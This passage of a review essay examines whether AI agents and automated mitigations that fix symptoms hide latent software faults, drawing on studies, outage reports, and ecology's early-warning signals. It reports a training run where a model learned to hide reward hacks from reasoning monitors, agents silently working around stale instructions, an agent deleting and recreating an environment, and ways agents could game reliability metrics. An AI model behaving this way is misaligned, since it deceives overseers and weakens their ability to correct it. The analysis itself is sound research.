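Gogleva and colleagues don't claim that these failure rates apply to real biology, and there is even less reason to apply them to online services. All seven models are older than the best ones available in late 2026. The study is most useful for showing that an agent can collect the evidence it needs, fix the symptom and still name the wrong cause. Preserving logs and memory dumps prevents one kind of signal loss, but it doesn't ensure that an agent interprets them correctly.

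### Correcting what an agent believes about a bug

Coding agents also make mistakes because they misunderstand the code or the task. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, examined the written reasoning from 400 attempts at software tasks, 188 of which ended in an incorrect patch. They traced 127 of those patches to a false statement in the reasoning, such as that a program already handled every email field when it handled only the first two. When they corrected the statement and let the agent continue, it fixed the related defect in 89% of cases.

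But finding the harmful statements is hard. Nearly all the successful attempts also contained false statements, and in the failed attempts only about one false statement in 26 led to a defect. An engineer who checked every false statement would spend most of the time on harmless ones. Correcting all the harmful statements completed only 12% of the failed tasks, often because other defects remained.

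Another approach is to give the agent a better account of the failure before it starts the repair. Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, built a tool called FORECAST that runs a program's passing and failing tests and records how they differ. It lists up to ten differences in the order they occur, and this list is called a *cause chain*. In one example, a function should return the middle one of three numbers. The useful clue is that the second number is smaller than the first in the failing test, while the two are equal in the passing one. Pointing to the faulty line wouldn't explain the failure, because both tests run it.

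Smytzek and colleagues tested five repair agents on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from Python projects. With cause chains, the average share of issues solved rose from 48.5% to 70.9% for agents using Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 31.2% to 56.1% for those using the open model Qwen3.5. The gain ranged from 8 to 45 percentage points depending on the agent and model. SWE-agent and a simplified version of it, neither of which could see the developers' tests, gained 11 to 31 points.

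About half of the chains that the researchers inspected listed no cause near the fault. The chains still helped the agents, probably because they showed which code the failing test used and where its values began to differ. A chain from a different bug in the same project didn't help, so the gain didn't come just from having more text. Putting the differences in random order removed about 60% of the gain, and giving only their locations removed about 90%.

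The method needs a test that reproduces the failure. In this study, the tests came from developers who had already fixed the bug. A team that has just restarted a crashed service would first have to write such a test, and if the restart erased the memory that showed what went wrong, the team might not know what to test. The gains were also measured by counting patches that pass tests. One of the researchers compared 100 successful patches with the developers' versions and found that 12 missed part of the intended behaviour, so patches still need better checks even when the diagnosis improves.

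### When agents keep changing the same code

Tests of single patches can't show whether faults build up. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents three maintenance tasks in a row on the same program. For the second and third tasks, each agent worked once from its own earlier changes and once from human developers' changes. The study tested five agent systems and two inexpensive models on 100 such sequences from 50 Python projects.

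Agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they built on their own work. When success also required every test from the earlier tasks to pass, the gap grew to 14 points, and nearly all of it came from faults the agents had left behind.

| Code the agent had produced in the earlier tasks | Number of later tasks | Success from the developers' code | Success from the agent's own code |
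|---|---|---|---|
| Failed some tests from earlier tasks | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passed all tests from earlier tasks | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

About two-thirds of the later tasks began with inherited faults, and the agents almost never removed all of them. The faults also made new work harder. Judged only on the new task, agents succeeded 7.6 percentage points less often when they started from faulty code than when they started from the developers' version. But when the agents' code passed all the earlier tests, it was about as good a starting point as the developers' code.

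This is some of the most direct evidence from a controlled test that faults accumulate, although it probably overstates the problem for a real company. The agents never saw the tests that their earlier work had failed, and nobody asked them to look for old faults. A company would normally add those tests to its collection and see the failures. In 28% of the cases with inherited faults, the agent had made no valid change in the preceding task, which a manager would probably notice. Pan and colleagues also selected project histories in which the developers' code passed the tests, so the comparison doesn't show how many faults people would have left.

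*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) seems less favourable to agents. In most comparisons across four benchmarks and four models, a second change succeeded less often on agent-written code than on human-written code. Standard measures of code quality didn't explain this gap well. The clearest sign in the code was that the agent's version behaved slightly differently from the human one. This fits Pan and colleagues' results, since in both studies the problems came more from what the code did than from how tidy it was.

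Agents' code does get untidier, however. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had agents build a program from scratch and then extend it up to seven times as the requirements changed. In 77% of the runs, a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in functions with many branches, and in 75.5% a growing share of the code was redundant or duplicated. Both problems were at least twice as severe as in 473 open-source Python projects, where they also grew more slowly. Agents told to write good code started with cleaner code, but it then deteriorated just as fast. These changes may make faults harder to find, but they aren't latent faults themselves. Pan and colleagues found no link between the complexity of an agent's change and failure on the next task, but their sequences had only three steps.

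Results from longer sequences suggest that mistakes spread. In one project in *SWE-Milestone* (2026), errors from early stages carried into later ones. Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively cheap model, did better on separate tasks than much stronger models when they had to build on their own work. *SWE-CI* (2026) found that agents broke working features more often as maintenance went on, although for 11 of the 20 models each new break tended to affect fewer tests.

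### Working around an outdated instruction

A study of outdated instructions comes closest to what Tucker and Edmondson saw in hospitals. Many software projects keep a file that tells coding agents how to run tests and where to find things, and agents read it at the start of every session. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) found three projects in which one line of this file had become wrong after someone moved the code it referred to. In 732 runs with different versions of the line, they asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to fix ordinary bugs in those projects.

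The agents followed the outdated line in 133 runs. They worked around it in 130 of those, usually within a few steps, and fixed nearly all the bugs. They mentioned the problem in their final report in only 21 runs. They never corrected the line or recommended correcting it, so the next agent to need it would run into the same problem.

One of the outdated lines gave a command for running tests in a folder that no longer existed. Agents usually passed the output through a second command to shorten it, and the system then reported that the second command had succeeded. As a result, in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with this line, its first check of the bug fix ran no tests, yet the system recorded no error. Sonnet usually mentioned the missing folder if it found the problem while checking its fix (17 of 20 runs), but never if it found the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug (0 of 20).

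The errors had little effect on the agents' work. Sonnet needed about two extra steps per run with the outdated test command, and the researchers couldn't detect a difference in the other cases. The agents were also only asked to fix a bug, and the projects' maintainers had missed the errors too, even though they had edited the three files 2, 13 and 4 times since the lines became wrong.

The agents mentioned the underlying problem in 16% of the runs where they encountered it, compared with 7% of the nurses' responses. The two settings are too different to rank agents against people. Mehtiyev and colleagues did not instruct their agents to report or correct any outdated line they found, as a company could, so the 16% reflects the agents' default behavior and may be well below the rate if they were asked.

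## Records from deployed systems

Companies run the same systems for years, much longer than the few hours or few tasks of a controlled test, so their records could show whether faults build up while software keeps fixing their symptoms. Most of these records concern automation simpler than AI agents, because programs that restart, reroute and resize services were common long before agents were.

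### Software that needs restarting

Some programs work worse the longer they run because they fail to release memory, leave files open or let small rounding errors add up. Engineers call this *software ageing*. Many teams deal with it by restarting the program on a schedule, which is called *software rejuvenation*. A team that runs several copies of a service can restart them one at a time without customers noticing.

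A scheduled restart is a deliberate decision to live with a latent fault. This is often sensible, but the schedule can hide a change in the fault. Suppose the payment service takes 72 hours to fill its memory and restarts every 24 hours, so its memory never gets more than a third full. If a new release triples the rate of the leak, memory will fill up just as each restart is due. A team that counts crashes will see no difference, although the service has no safety margin left.

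The Patriot, a US air-defence missile system, had a clock error that made it depend on restarts. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US government's audit agency, explains the error. When the Patriot's radar detects a missile, its computer predicts where the missile will appear next and examines only that region, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second from when it was switched on. It converted this count to seconds with 24 bits of precision, which introduced a tiny error that grew in proportion to the running time.

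| Hours of continuous running | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the gate had shifted so far that the system would search the wrong place. Rebooting set the clock back to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. A reboot every eight hours would have kept the shift within 55 metres and taken less than five minutes a day.

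The Army designed the Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours at each site. If crews switched it off for each move, they also reset its clock, which probably kept the fault harmless without anyone knowing. In the Gulf War, Patriot batteries stayed in place and ran for much longer.

US commanders decided against attaching data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February 1991 the Patriot's project office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The office released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but it gave no time limit, and GAO doesn't mention any instruction to reboot. Officials had assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to miss a target.

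On 25 February, after running for more than 100 hours, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software arrived the next day.

In this case the engineers had found and repaired the cause, but the soldiers died because no mitigation was in place while the repair was on its way. The case also suggests a danger in relying on an operations agent. If a service has come to depend on the agent's restarts without anyone noticing, replacing the agent or changing its settings may expose a fault that nobody knew about.

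### Overloads that outlast their trigger

Removing whatever started an incident doesn't always end it. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term *metastable failure* for cases where a temporary problem pushes a system into an overload that then sustains itself. The invented server in the ecology section, which stayed overloaded because customers' programs kept retrying, was an example.

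In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) produced such a retry storm on purpose. Their test database handled about 6,200 requests a second. A client that got no answer within three seconds resent its request, up to four times. The researchers then took away most of the main server's processor time for ten seconds. Requests queued for longer than three seconds, so the clients resent them. By the time the researchers restored the processor time, the retries had created more work than the server could do. New requests also waited about three seconds, so clients retried those too. Attempts peaked at about 20,000 a second, while successful requests fell by about 90%. The server still hadn't recovered when the run ended several minutes later.

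Small changes to the experiment decided whether the storm took hold:

| Requests per second | Processor time removed | Duration | Did the database recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,200 | 78% | 10 seconds | Yes |
| 6,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | No |
| 6,200 | 80% | 9 seconds | Yes |
| 4,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Yes |

The second and third rows strongly support fast mitigation, since ending the trigger one second earlier prevented the whole failure. But the AI agents that companies describe take minutes to reach a conclusion, so only simple automation could act in time in a case like this.

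Huang and colleagues also give a formula for the load below which a system always recovers once the trigger has gone:

*C*ₛₜₐᵦₗₑ = *C*ₙₒᵣₘ / (*w*ₗ × *w*꜀)

*C*ₙₒᵣₘ is the system's normal capacity, *w*ₗ is the largest factor by which retries and similar effects can multiply the load, and *w*꜀ is the largest factor by which overload can divide the capacity. The invented server could handle 100 requests a second and received up to three attempts at each, so its threshold was about 33. If overload also halved its capacity, the threshold would fall to about 17. The payment service could suffer from both effects because its memory was full and it received retries. Huang and colleagues describe a similar loop at Twitter, where longer queues caused more garbage collection, which slowed the work and lengthened the queues further. Engineers reduced the load three times, but performance stayed below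 target until the service restarted.

Companies knowingly run above the threshold because it is cheaper. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache answers 90% of them. If the cache fails, the database gets ten times the requests it can handle.

This makes "root cause" harder to apply. An engineer who rolls back a bad release has removed the trigger and may naturally record it as the cause. Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, agrees with Bronson and colleagues that the root cause is the loop that sustains the overload. He writes that a team that fixes only triggers will fail to prevent similar outages with slightly different triggers (Brooker, 2021). An agent could therefore diagnose every trigger correctly and roll back every bad release, but still leave the most dangerous latent fault in place.

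### Twenty-two real cases

Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports to find out how often this happens outside the laboratory. They describe 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, including the one at Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of them. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors or latent bugs, and about 35% of the incidents involved a surge in load. The outages most often lasted between four and ten hours. Engineers usually had to turn work away to end them, and sometimes also restarted servers.

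Some of the remedies made the system more fragile. In a 2014 outage at AWS, storage servers overloaded a locking service with retries, then stopped retrying and stopped serving data. Engineers concluded that the servers had stopped retrying too soon and decided to make them continue. That made recovery from a brief fault more likely, but in a larger one the retries could add to the overload and so cause more retries. About a year later, another AWS database had a similar failure, in which servers kept retrying.

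Spotify's engineers responded to a retry storm in 2013 by adding more logging for failed requests, so that they could understand the next one. When the next one came that June, writing the logs made each retry use more resources and worsened the overload. Preserving evidence is usually good advice for an operations agent, but collecting it during an overload adds to the load.

The survey can't show how common metastable failures are, because Huang and colleagues searched specifically for them and several reports left the mechanism unclear. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes them as rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by Amazon employees, offers a likely reason. It says automatic mechanisms prevent or relieve the vast majority of public cloud failures, but metastable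 failures are a rare class that doesn't recover that way.

The public record of outages seems to have a suppression bias. Automation handles the ordinary failures, so the outages that make the news are mostly ones it couldn't handle or helped to cause. Someone who read only the news reports would overestimate how often automation does harm.

### The cloud outages of autumn 2025

Three large cloud companies had outages in autumn 2025 that involved automation and a dormant fault. None was a failure of an AI agent. Joe Vaccaro, an executive at the network company Cisco, compares them in SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026).

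The AWS outage in October began with two automated systems that managed DNS records, the directory entries that tell programs where to find DynamoDB, an AWS database service. One system was running late and wrote an outdated configuration over the current one. At the same moment, a cleanup started by the other system removed that outdated configuration, which left DynamoDB's entry empty. In its account of the outage, AWS calls this a latent race condition, a fault that shows up only when two processes run in an unlucky order. The automation couldn't repair the empty entry, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

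The trouble continued after they did this. The system that manages AWS's virtual machines had lost contact with many of its servers, and its attempts to restore contact timed out before finishing. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it closely resembles a metastable failure. Engineers ended it by limiting incoming work and restarting some of the machines.

At Azure Front Door, Microsoft's service for routing web traffic, one program generated faulty metadata and an automated check blocked it. The cleanup that followed triggered a dormant bug in a third component. At Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds them up, a change to database permissions caused duplicate entries in a file used to recognize bots. Automation distributed the file, which now exceeded the size limit of the program handling customer traffic. Vaccaro writes that this program correctly enforced its limit, but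 according to Cloudflare's own report it crashed.

These cases support the concern that a latent fault can go unnoticed until routine work combines it with something else. They give much less support to the idea that earlier mitigations had hidden the faults. The Azure case comes closest, because the automated check had dealt with the first problem before the cleanup exposed the second. But the check also stopped faulty data from spreading, which seems to be a benefit.

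Vaccaro argues that agents will make such interactions more common, since one may add database capacity while another removes it to save money. The concern is reasonable, but the example is hypothetical, and Vaccaro manages Cisco's assurance business, which benefits when customers want more monitoring.

### AI agents that investigate and report

Two of the more detailed accounts of AI agents in production describe agents that leave mitigation to people. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes one used by the Amazon team behind Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. When an alarm opens a ticket, the agent investigates and posts its evidence for the on-call engineer. It has completed thousands of runs, and 96.9% of its calls to other tools only read information. Its access to the team's AWS accounts is read-only, so it can't restart a service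 and destroy the evidence.

In one investigation, an agent matched each error with a record of where the request had gone, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from just two of the isolated groups of servers. Following this up exposed a latent bug in software that the team depended on. People could easily have missed the bug at a weekend. The errors had looked like a shortage of capacity for an entire AI model, and an engineer who accepted that first impression might have asked for more capacity.

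Somarouthu makes another example sound more conclusive than it is. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off because a model's answers were stalling. In under 14 minutes, the agent had posted a diagnosis that the cause was either a bug or a problem with scaling capacity. That narrows the search but doesn't establish whether the system has a fault that somebody needs to repair.

The agent also corrects documentation that has misled it, unlike the coding agents in the study of outdated instructions, which worked around the error. Engineers store each correction once, and every later session receives it. Sharing corrections this way can also spread mistakes. The team found that the program collecting the corrections had at one point accepted whatever text was waiting.

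Meta has published more systematic figures. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, also advisory, that has worked on several thousand incidents at the company and investigates several thousand alerts a month. It identified the exact root cause in 45% of the cases that Meta scored, and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. Restating the symptom or naming only the affected component didn't count as exact. AWS advertises a root-cause accuracy of 94% for its own agent, but the two companies may have chosen very different incidents and scoring rules.

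| Type of cause | Diviner found the exact cause | Diviner gave a useful direction |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, hardware and network | 55% | 65% |
| Traffic and scaling | 42% | 65% |
| Code and its deployment | 40% | 54% |
| Memory leaks and exhausted resources | 30% | 45% |
| Experiments on live users | 25% | 36% |

Memory leaks are among the causes Diviner finds least often, and a restart easily relieves them. An agent with the same abilities and permission to restart services could relieve many leaks without finding them. Ghosh and colleagues attribute Diviner's poor results on some causes partly to missing evidence, such as records of memory use over time, so better data might help more than a better model.

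Even the 45% may be too favourable. Meta scored a case only if people had reviewed the incident and reliably explained its cause. The figures therefore leave out incidents that nobody could explain, which are the ones most likely to leave a latent fault behind.

Incidents in which people used Diviner took about 52% less time to mitigate (95% confidence interval 46% to 58%) and about 15% less effort before mitigation. Incidents weren't randomly assigned to Diviner, and Ghosh and colleagues note that incident types, staffing and monitoring may have differed between the groups. Teams that hadn't added their own diagnostic procedures saw a reduction of only 0–10%. In a fairer comparison, the same Claude model worked on the same past incidents with and without Diviner's procedures and tools, which raised its score for identifying exact causes by 11 percentage points.

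These results concern the time before mitigation, so they can't show whether engineers later removed more causes. Diviner could plausibly increase the number of repairs because it investigates some alerts before they are serious enough to open an incident, which typically gives it a head start of about half an hour. It could also reduce the pressure to repair anything if incidents become so short that nobody minds if they recur.

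### When an agent's change causes the outage

Other records come from agents that were allowed to make changes, and companies dispute what some of these records show. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that AWS had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro make changes to a system. The newspaper's unnamed sources said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Reuters journalists Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh.

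Amazon replied that the cause was user error, because someone had misconfigured the access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the interruption was limited to one of 39 regions and affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. It also denied the newspaper's report of a second outage. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

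The two accounts are compatible on the main point. The access controls allowed Kiro to delete and rebuild the environment, and Kiro chose to do it. This is an extreme form of restart, which can clear a fault's symptoms along with most of the evidence. But neither account explains what problem Kiro was trying to fix or whether the rebuilt system still had it. The case is evidence that agents with wide permissions can cause an outage, but it provides little evidence about hidden faults.

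Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon said only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, and none were caused by AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The outdated page was a latent fault. It may have been harmless while people who knew the system ignored it, but it became dangerous when the tool presented its contents as current advice.

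AWS also describes how customers can connect an investigation to a repair. When its operations agent completes a mitigation plan, the plan goes automatically to Kiro, which can edit files and run commands without approval for each step. This could raise the share of incidents that lead to a root-cause repair, because nobody has to remember to file an issue. But if the diagnosis is wrong, it could also turn a temporary workaround into permanent code.

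### Surveys and code repositories

Agents that write code may affect the number of latent faults more than agents that answer alerts do, because code-writing agents change how fast new faults arrive. Google's DORA programme surveys software professionals about how their teams work. Its 2024 report, *Accelerate State of DevOps*, associated greater use of AI with less stable software delivery and slightly lower throughput. The 2025 report associated greater use of AI with higher throughput, but still with less stable delivery.

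Such a survey can't establish that AI caused the instability. Teams that adopt AI early may also release more often, work on newer products or be under more pressure. The respondents judge their own teams, and may notice AI-related failures more readily because they expect them. DORA's researchers suggested that AI leads people to make larger changes, which are riskier whether a person or an AI writes them. If so, a team could avoid much of the problem by keeping its changes small.

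The stability measure also counts only failures that people notice, such as a release that needs an urgent fix, so it can miss latent faults.

Repository studies don't rely on people's opinions. GitClear, a company that sells code-analysis tools, reported in *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) that as AI assistants spread, duplicated code became more common and developers reorganized existing code less. Duplication matters for root-cause repair because someone who corrects a fault in one copy may leave it in the others. But companies also changed their staffing, projects and tools during those years, and the overall rise in duplication doesn't show how much of the duplicated code AI wrote or whether that code contained more faults.

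### What companies choose to publish

Companies publish reports about outages that customers noticed and articles about agents that worked well. They have little reason to publish the causes of failure they know about but haven't repaired. Amazon says it reviews incidents internally whether or not they affected customers, so records of smaller failures exist, but outsiders rarely see them.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a study from inside Microsoft, examined all 156 high-severity incidents over three months in a service that runs AI models. About 28% required a hotfix, an urgent correction to the software. Engineers mitigated many of the others by redirecting traffic, moving work to different machines or adding capacity. If a company followed such incidents for another six months and recorded which causes somebody had removed, it could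 directly estimate how often people fix the causes of the failures they see. It could then compare that rate with the rate for incidents that an agent had handled.

The Patriot report is unusually informative because its investigators came from outside the organization that built or operated the system. They interviewed the people involved, examined the program's instructions and checked the Army's correction by repeating the key calculations. The inquiry followed 28 deaths and took about seven months. A service that an agent restarts every night without customers noticing is unlikely to be investigated as thoroughly.

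## Measures that could reveal hidden fragility

Outsiders rarely learn which causes a company has repaired, but the company could find out itself. Much of the data it needs already passes through its monitoring systems and its agent's logs. The two most obvious measures, the number of incidents and the time to restore service, are not enough because both can improve while latent faults build up.

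### Why the usual figures can improve

An incident count includes only events that a person or program records as incidents. If an agent restarts a payment service before the alert goes off, the count does not rise, even if the code is still faulty.

The average time to restore service can fall even as a service becomes less reliable. Suppose an agent resolves easy incidents in a minute but never repairs their causes, so they happen four times as often. The neglected faults also combine to cause one more hard incident. The average can still fall because so many of the incidents last only a minute.

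| | Month before the agent | Month with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy incidents | 10, lasting 10 minutes each | 40, lasting 1 minute each |
| Hard incidents | 2, lasting 120 minutes each | 3, lasting 120 minutes each |
| Mean time to restore | 28 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Total time out of service | 340 minutes | 400 minutes |

The mean falls by two-thirds although customers lose an extra hour of service. The repeated easy incidents pull the mean down, so leaving their causes in place makes the agent look better. If the company excludes the incidents that the agent handled alone, the mean rises to 120 minutes. That figure is also misleading, because it would be the same if the number of hard incidents had stayed at two.

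Total downtime and the number of hard incidents are less misleading, but they get worse only after the faults have done harm. A change from two hard incidents to three could also easily be due to chance.

Incident reviews may not mention the agent. Sayali Patil, who has built reliability and automation systems at Cisco and Splunk, writes in a guest post for VentureBeat that most organizations have no category for an outage started by an agent's action, so they file it as a restart, a slowdown or a shortage of connections. Nobody can use such records to work out how often the agent makes things worse.

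### A penalty that hid shortcuts

In a small training run at Google, measurements showed a visible sign improving while the problem behind it grew. The run did not lead to a production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the company's approach to safety for one of its language models. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

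Models like this write out their reasoning before they answer. In training they sometimes find ways to earn a good grade without doing the task properly, known as reward hacks. In this run, a penalty for reward hacks accidentally applied to the written reasoning, so the model had an incentive to stop mentioning reward hacks there.

During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that hacking was disappearing. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused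 the decline in mentions, although this is only one comparison.

When an agent restarts a payment service, it clears the alert by changing the state of a program, whereas the penalty changed the model's behavior. Nobody is training the service to hide its memory leak, so any loss of evidence is a side effect of the restart.

The parallel is closer for the agent's own reports, because training an agent to raise few alarms puts the same kind of pressure on those reports as the penalty put on the reasoning. The agent could end up mentioning fewer problems while leaving just as many behind. A company therefore has good reason to keep its measures of hidden faults out of the agent's training reward.

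### Slower recovery near a threshold

Ecologists have looked for warning signs in a system's fluctuations, which don't depend on anyone's reports. In Holling's picture of a ball in a bowl, the bowl gets flatter as the system approaches a threshold, so the ball takes longer to roll back after a push. Ecologists call this *critical slowing down*. In the simplest models, the recovery rate falls smoothly to zero at the point where the stable state disappears.

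A server also takes longer to recover from a burst of requests when it is busier. Suppose it can handle 100 requests a second and a brief burst leaves 200 extra requests waiting. If ordinary traffic is 60 requests a second, the server can handle 40 more and clears the queue in 5 seconds. If ordinary traffic is 95 a second, clearing the same queue takes 40 seconds.

When a system recovers slowly, new disturbances arrive before the effects of old ones have faded, so the effects accumulate and the variance of its measurements rises. Each measurement also resembles the previous one more closely, so the *autocorrelation* rises. An observer can calculate both from a series of readings without knowing what is weakening the system.

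Researchers have successfully tested the idea on a whole ecosystem. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), they gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilize its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the change was complete. *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown* lists other successes, in laboratory plankton and records of past climates. It adds that no warning will come if something pushes the system too quickly, a shock is too large or the measurements are too imprecise.

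### False alarms and missed collapses

A warning signal is useful only if it is usually absent when nothing is wrong. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured how well rising variance meets that standard. They used three data series, from a simulated population, a laboratory tank of water fleas and an Antarctic ice core. They fitted two models to each series, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a threshold. They generated 500 artificial series from each model and checked how well the trend in variance distinguished the two groups. They also tried a more demanding method, which compares how likely the data are under each model.

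| Data (number of points) | Collapses caught at 5% false alarms: rising variance | Same, comparing models | False alarms when catching 90% of collapses: rising variance | Same, comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population (40) | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas (16) | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core (121) | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

Rising variance did about as well for the water fleas and the ice core as an alarm that goes off at random for one series in twenty. The test favoured the method, because the artificial collapses all came from the kind of threshold that the method assumes.

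False alarms would be a serious problem for a company with many services. Suppose it has 1,000, of which 10 are close to a threshold, and rising variance works as well as it did for the simulated population. At a 5% false-alarm rate, rising variance would flag two or three of those 10 and about 50 healthy services. Only about one in twenty alarms would point to a real problem, so engineers would probably stop investigating them.

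A second objection is that such signals can seem reliable when people study only systems that collapsed. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated a population whose conditions never changed but which could still die out by chance. They selected 266 runs that ended in collapse and examined the data leading up to it. Many showed rising variance and autocorrelation, although the population had not been getting closer to a threshold. A team that reviews only crashed services could make this mistake, finding a convincing warning before each crash without checking how often healthy services show the same pattern.

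The ecologist John Drake suggested that this pattern might at least help predict collapses caused by chance. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2013) replied that the pattern appears during any large fluctuation, even in a system with only one stable state, which has no other state to collapse into. Large chance fluctuations are rare but happen quickly, so by the time the signal is visible, the fluctuation is already well under way.

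Early warning signals have also worked less well in real lakes than in the experimental one (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*). *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* points to one reason an observer could miss the signal. Near a threshold, only disturbances in one particular direction fade slowly. In a service, that direction might be the length of a queue, so a team that monitors processor use could see nothing unusual.

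Warning signals can also be hard to detect or interpret in software. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, note that in nonbiological systems the strength of the signal depends partly on how fast the transition happens. A faulty release can overload a safe service in minutes, which leaves no gradual trend to detect. Traffic also varies by hour and season, so variance can rise for harmless reasons.

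Boettiger and Hastings say the way to avoid the prosecutor's fallacy is to experiment on many copies of a system. This is rarely possible with a lake, but a company can run twenty copies of a service, raise the load on ten of them each day, and check whether the signal separates the two groups before relying on it.

### How an agent can hide the signal

Even a reliable signal could disappear once an agent starts correcting the fluctuations. Let *x*(*t*) be how far some reading, such as the length of a queue, is from its normal level at time *t*. The next reading is

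*x*(*t*+1) = (*c* − *k*)*x*(*t*) + noise

Here *c* is the share of a disturbance that would remain after one step if nobody intervened, and *k* is the share the agent removes. A healthy service has a low *c*. Without intervention, disturbances no longer fade when *c* = 1, and they grow when *c* is above 1.

The variance of the readings settles at 1/(1 − (*c* − *k*)²) times the variance of the noise. The agent's correction at each step is *k* times the reading, so the variance of the corrections is *k*² times the variance of the readings. Suppose the service deteriorates and the agent responds more strongly to compensate.

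| | Healthy service | Fragile service | Fragile service, agent switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c*, share of a disturbance that would remain | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| *k*, share the agent removes | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Autocorrelation of the readings | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Variance of the readings (noise = 1) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 10.3 |
| Variance of the corrections (noise = 1) | 0.044 | 0.46 | none |

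Both warning signals have vanished because the readings have the same variance and autocorrelation as before. No analysis of the readings alone could reveal the change, but it shows in the control effort, where the variance of the corrections has risen more than tenfold. Carpenter and colleagues warned that warning signals can disappear in this way when managers smooth out an ecosystem's fluctuations. With an agent, however, a company can examine the log of its corrections.

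To estimate the effect of the hidden change, suppose customers notice a problem whenever the reading is more than four times the typical size of the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, this happens in about one step in 7,400 while the agent is working. If the agent stops, it eventually happens in about one step in five. At one step a minute, the service goes from one bad minute every five days to about twelve every hour.

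The service could even cross the threshold without a visible change. If *c* rose to 1.05 and *k* to 0.75, the readings would still look the same, but the service would now work only because of the agent.

Control effort isn't a perfect measure either. If the agent had responded strongly from the start, with *k* fixed at 0.65, the variance of the corrections would rise by only 7% as *c* went from 0.5 to 0.95. The company would do better to estimate *c* directly, by adding each correction back to the next reading. With about 100 steps, the estimate would be accurate to within roughly 0.2.

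That calculation requires knowing how much each correction achieves. If the agent always responds in exact proportion to the reading, a strong correction to a fragile service looks the same in the log as a weak correction to a healthy one. Leaving out a few corrections at random would solve this, because the service recovers at its own rate on those steps.

### Four measures from ordinary records

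Most mitigations, such as restarts, are separate events that don't fit a smooth equation. A company can still count them and track what happens to each incident after it is closed.

| Measure | Data needed | Cost | How an agent could improve the figure without repairing anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions per million customer requests | Log of every restart, rollback and capacity change, plus traffic counts | Low | Make one large change instead of many small ones, or turn a restart into a scheduled job |
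| Share of closed incidents that recur within a fixed period | Incident records and a consistent way to recognize the same fault | Low, plus people's time to check a sample of the matches | File the repeat under a new name, or act before the next alert |
| Share of closed incidents with a confirmed cause | Saved evidence, a test system and a record of what changed | High, up to several days per incident | Write a test that reproduces the symptom but misses the cause |
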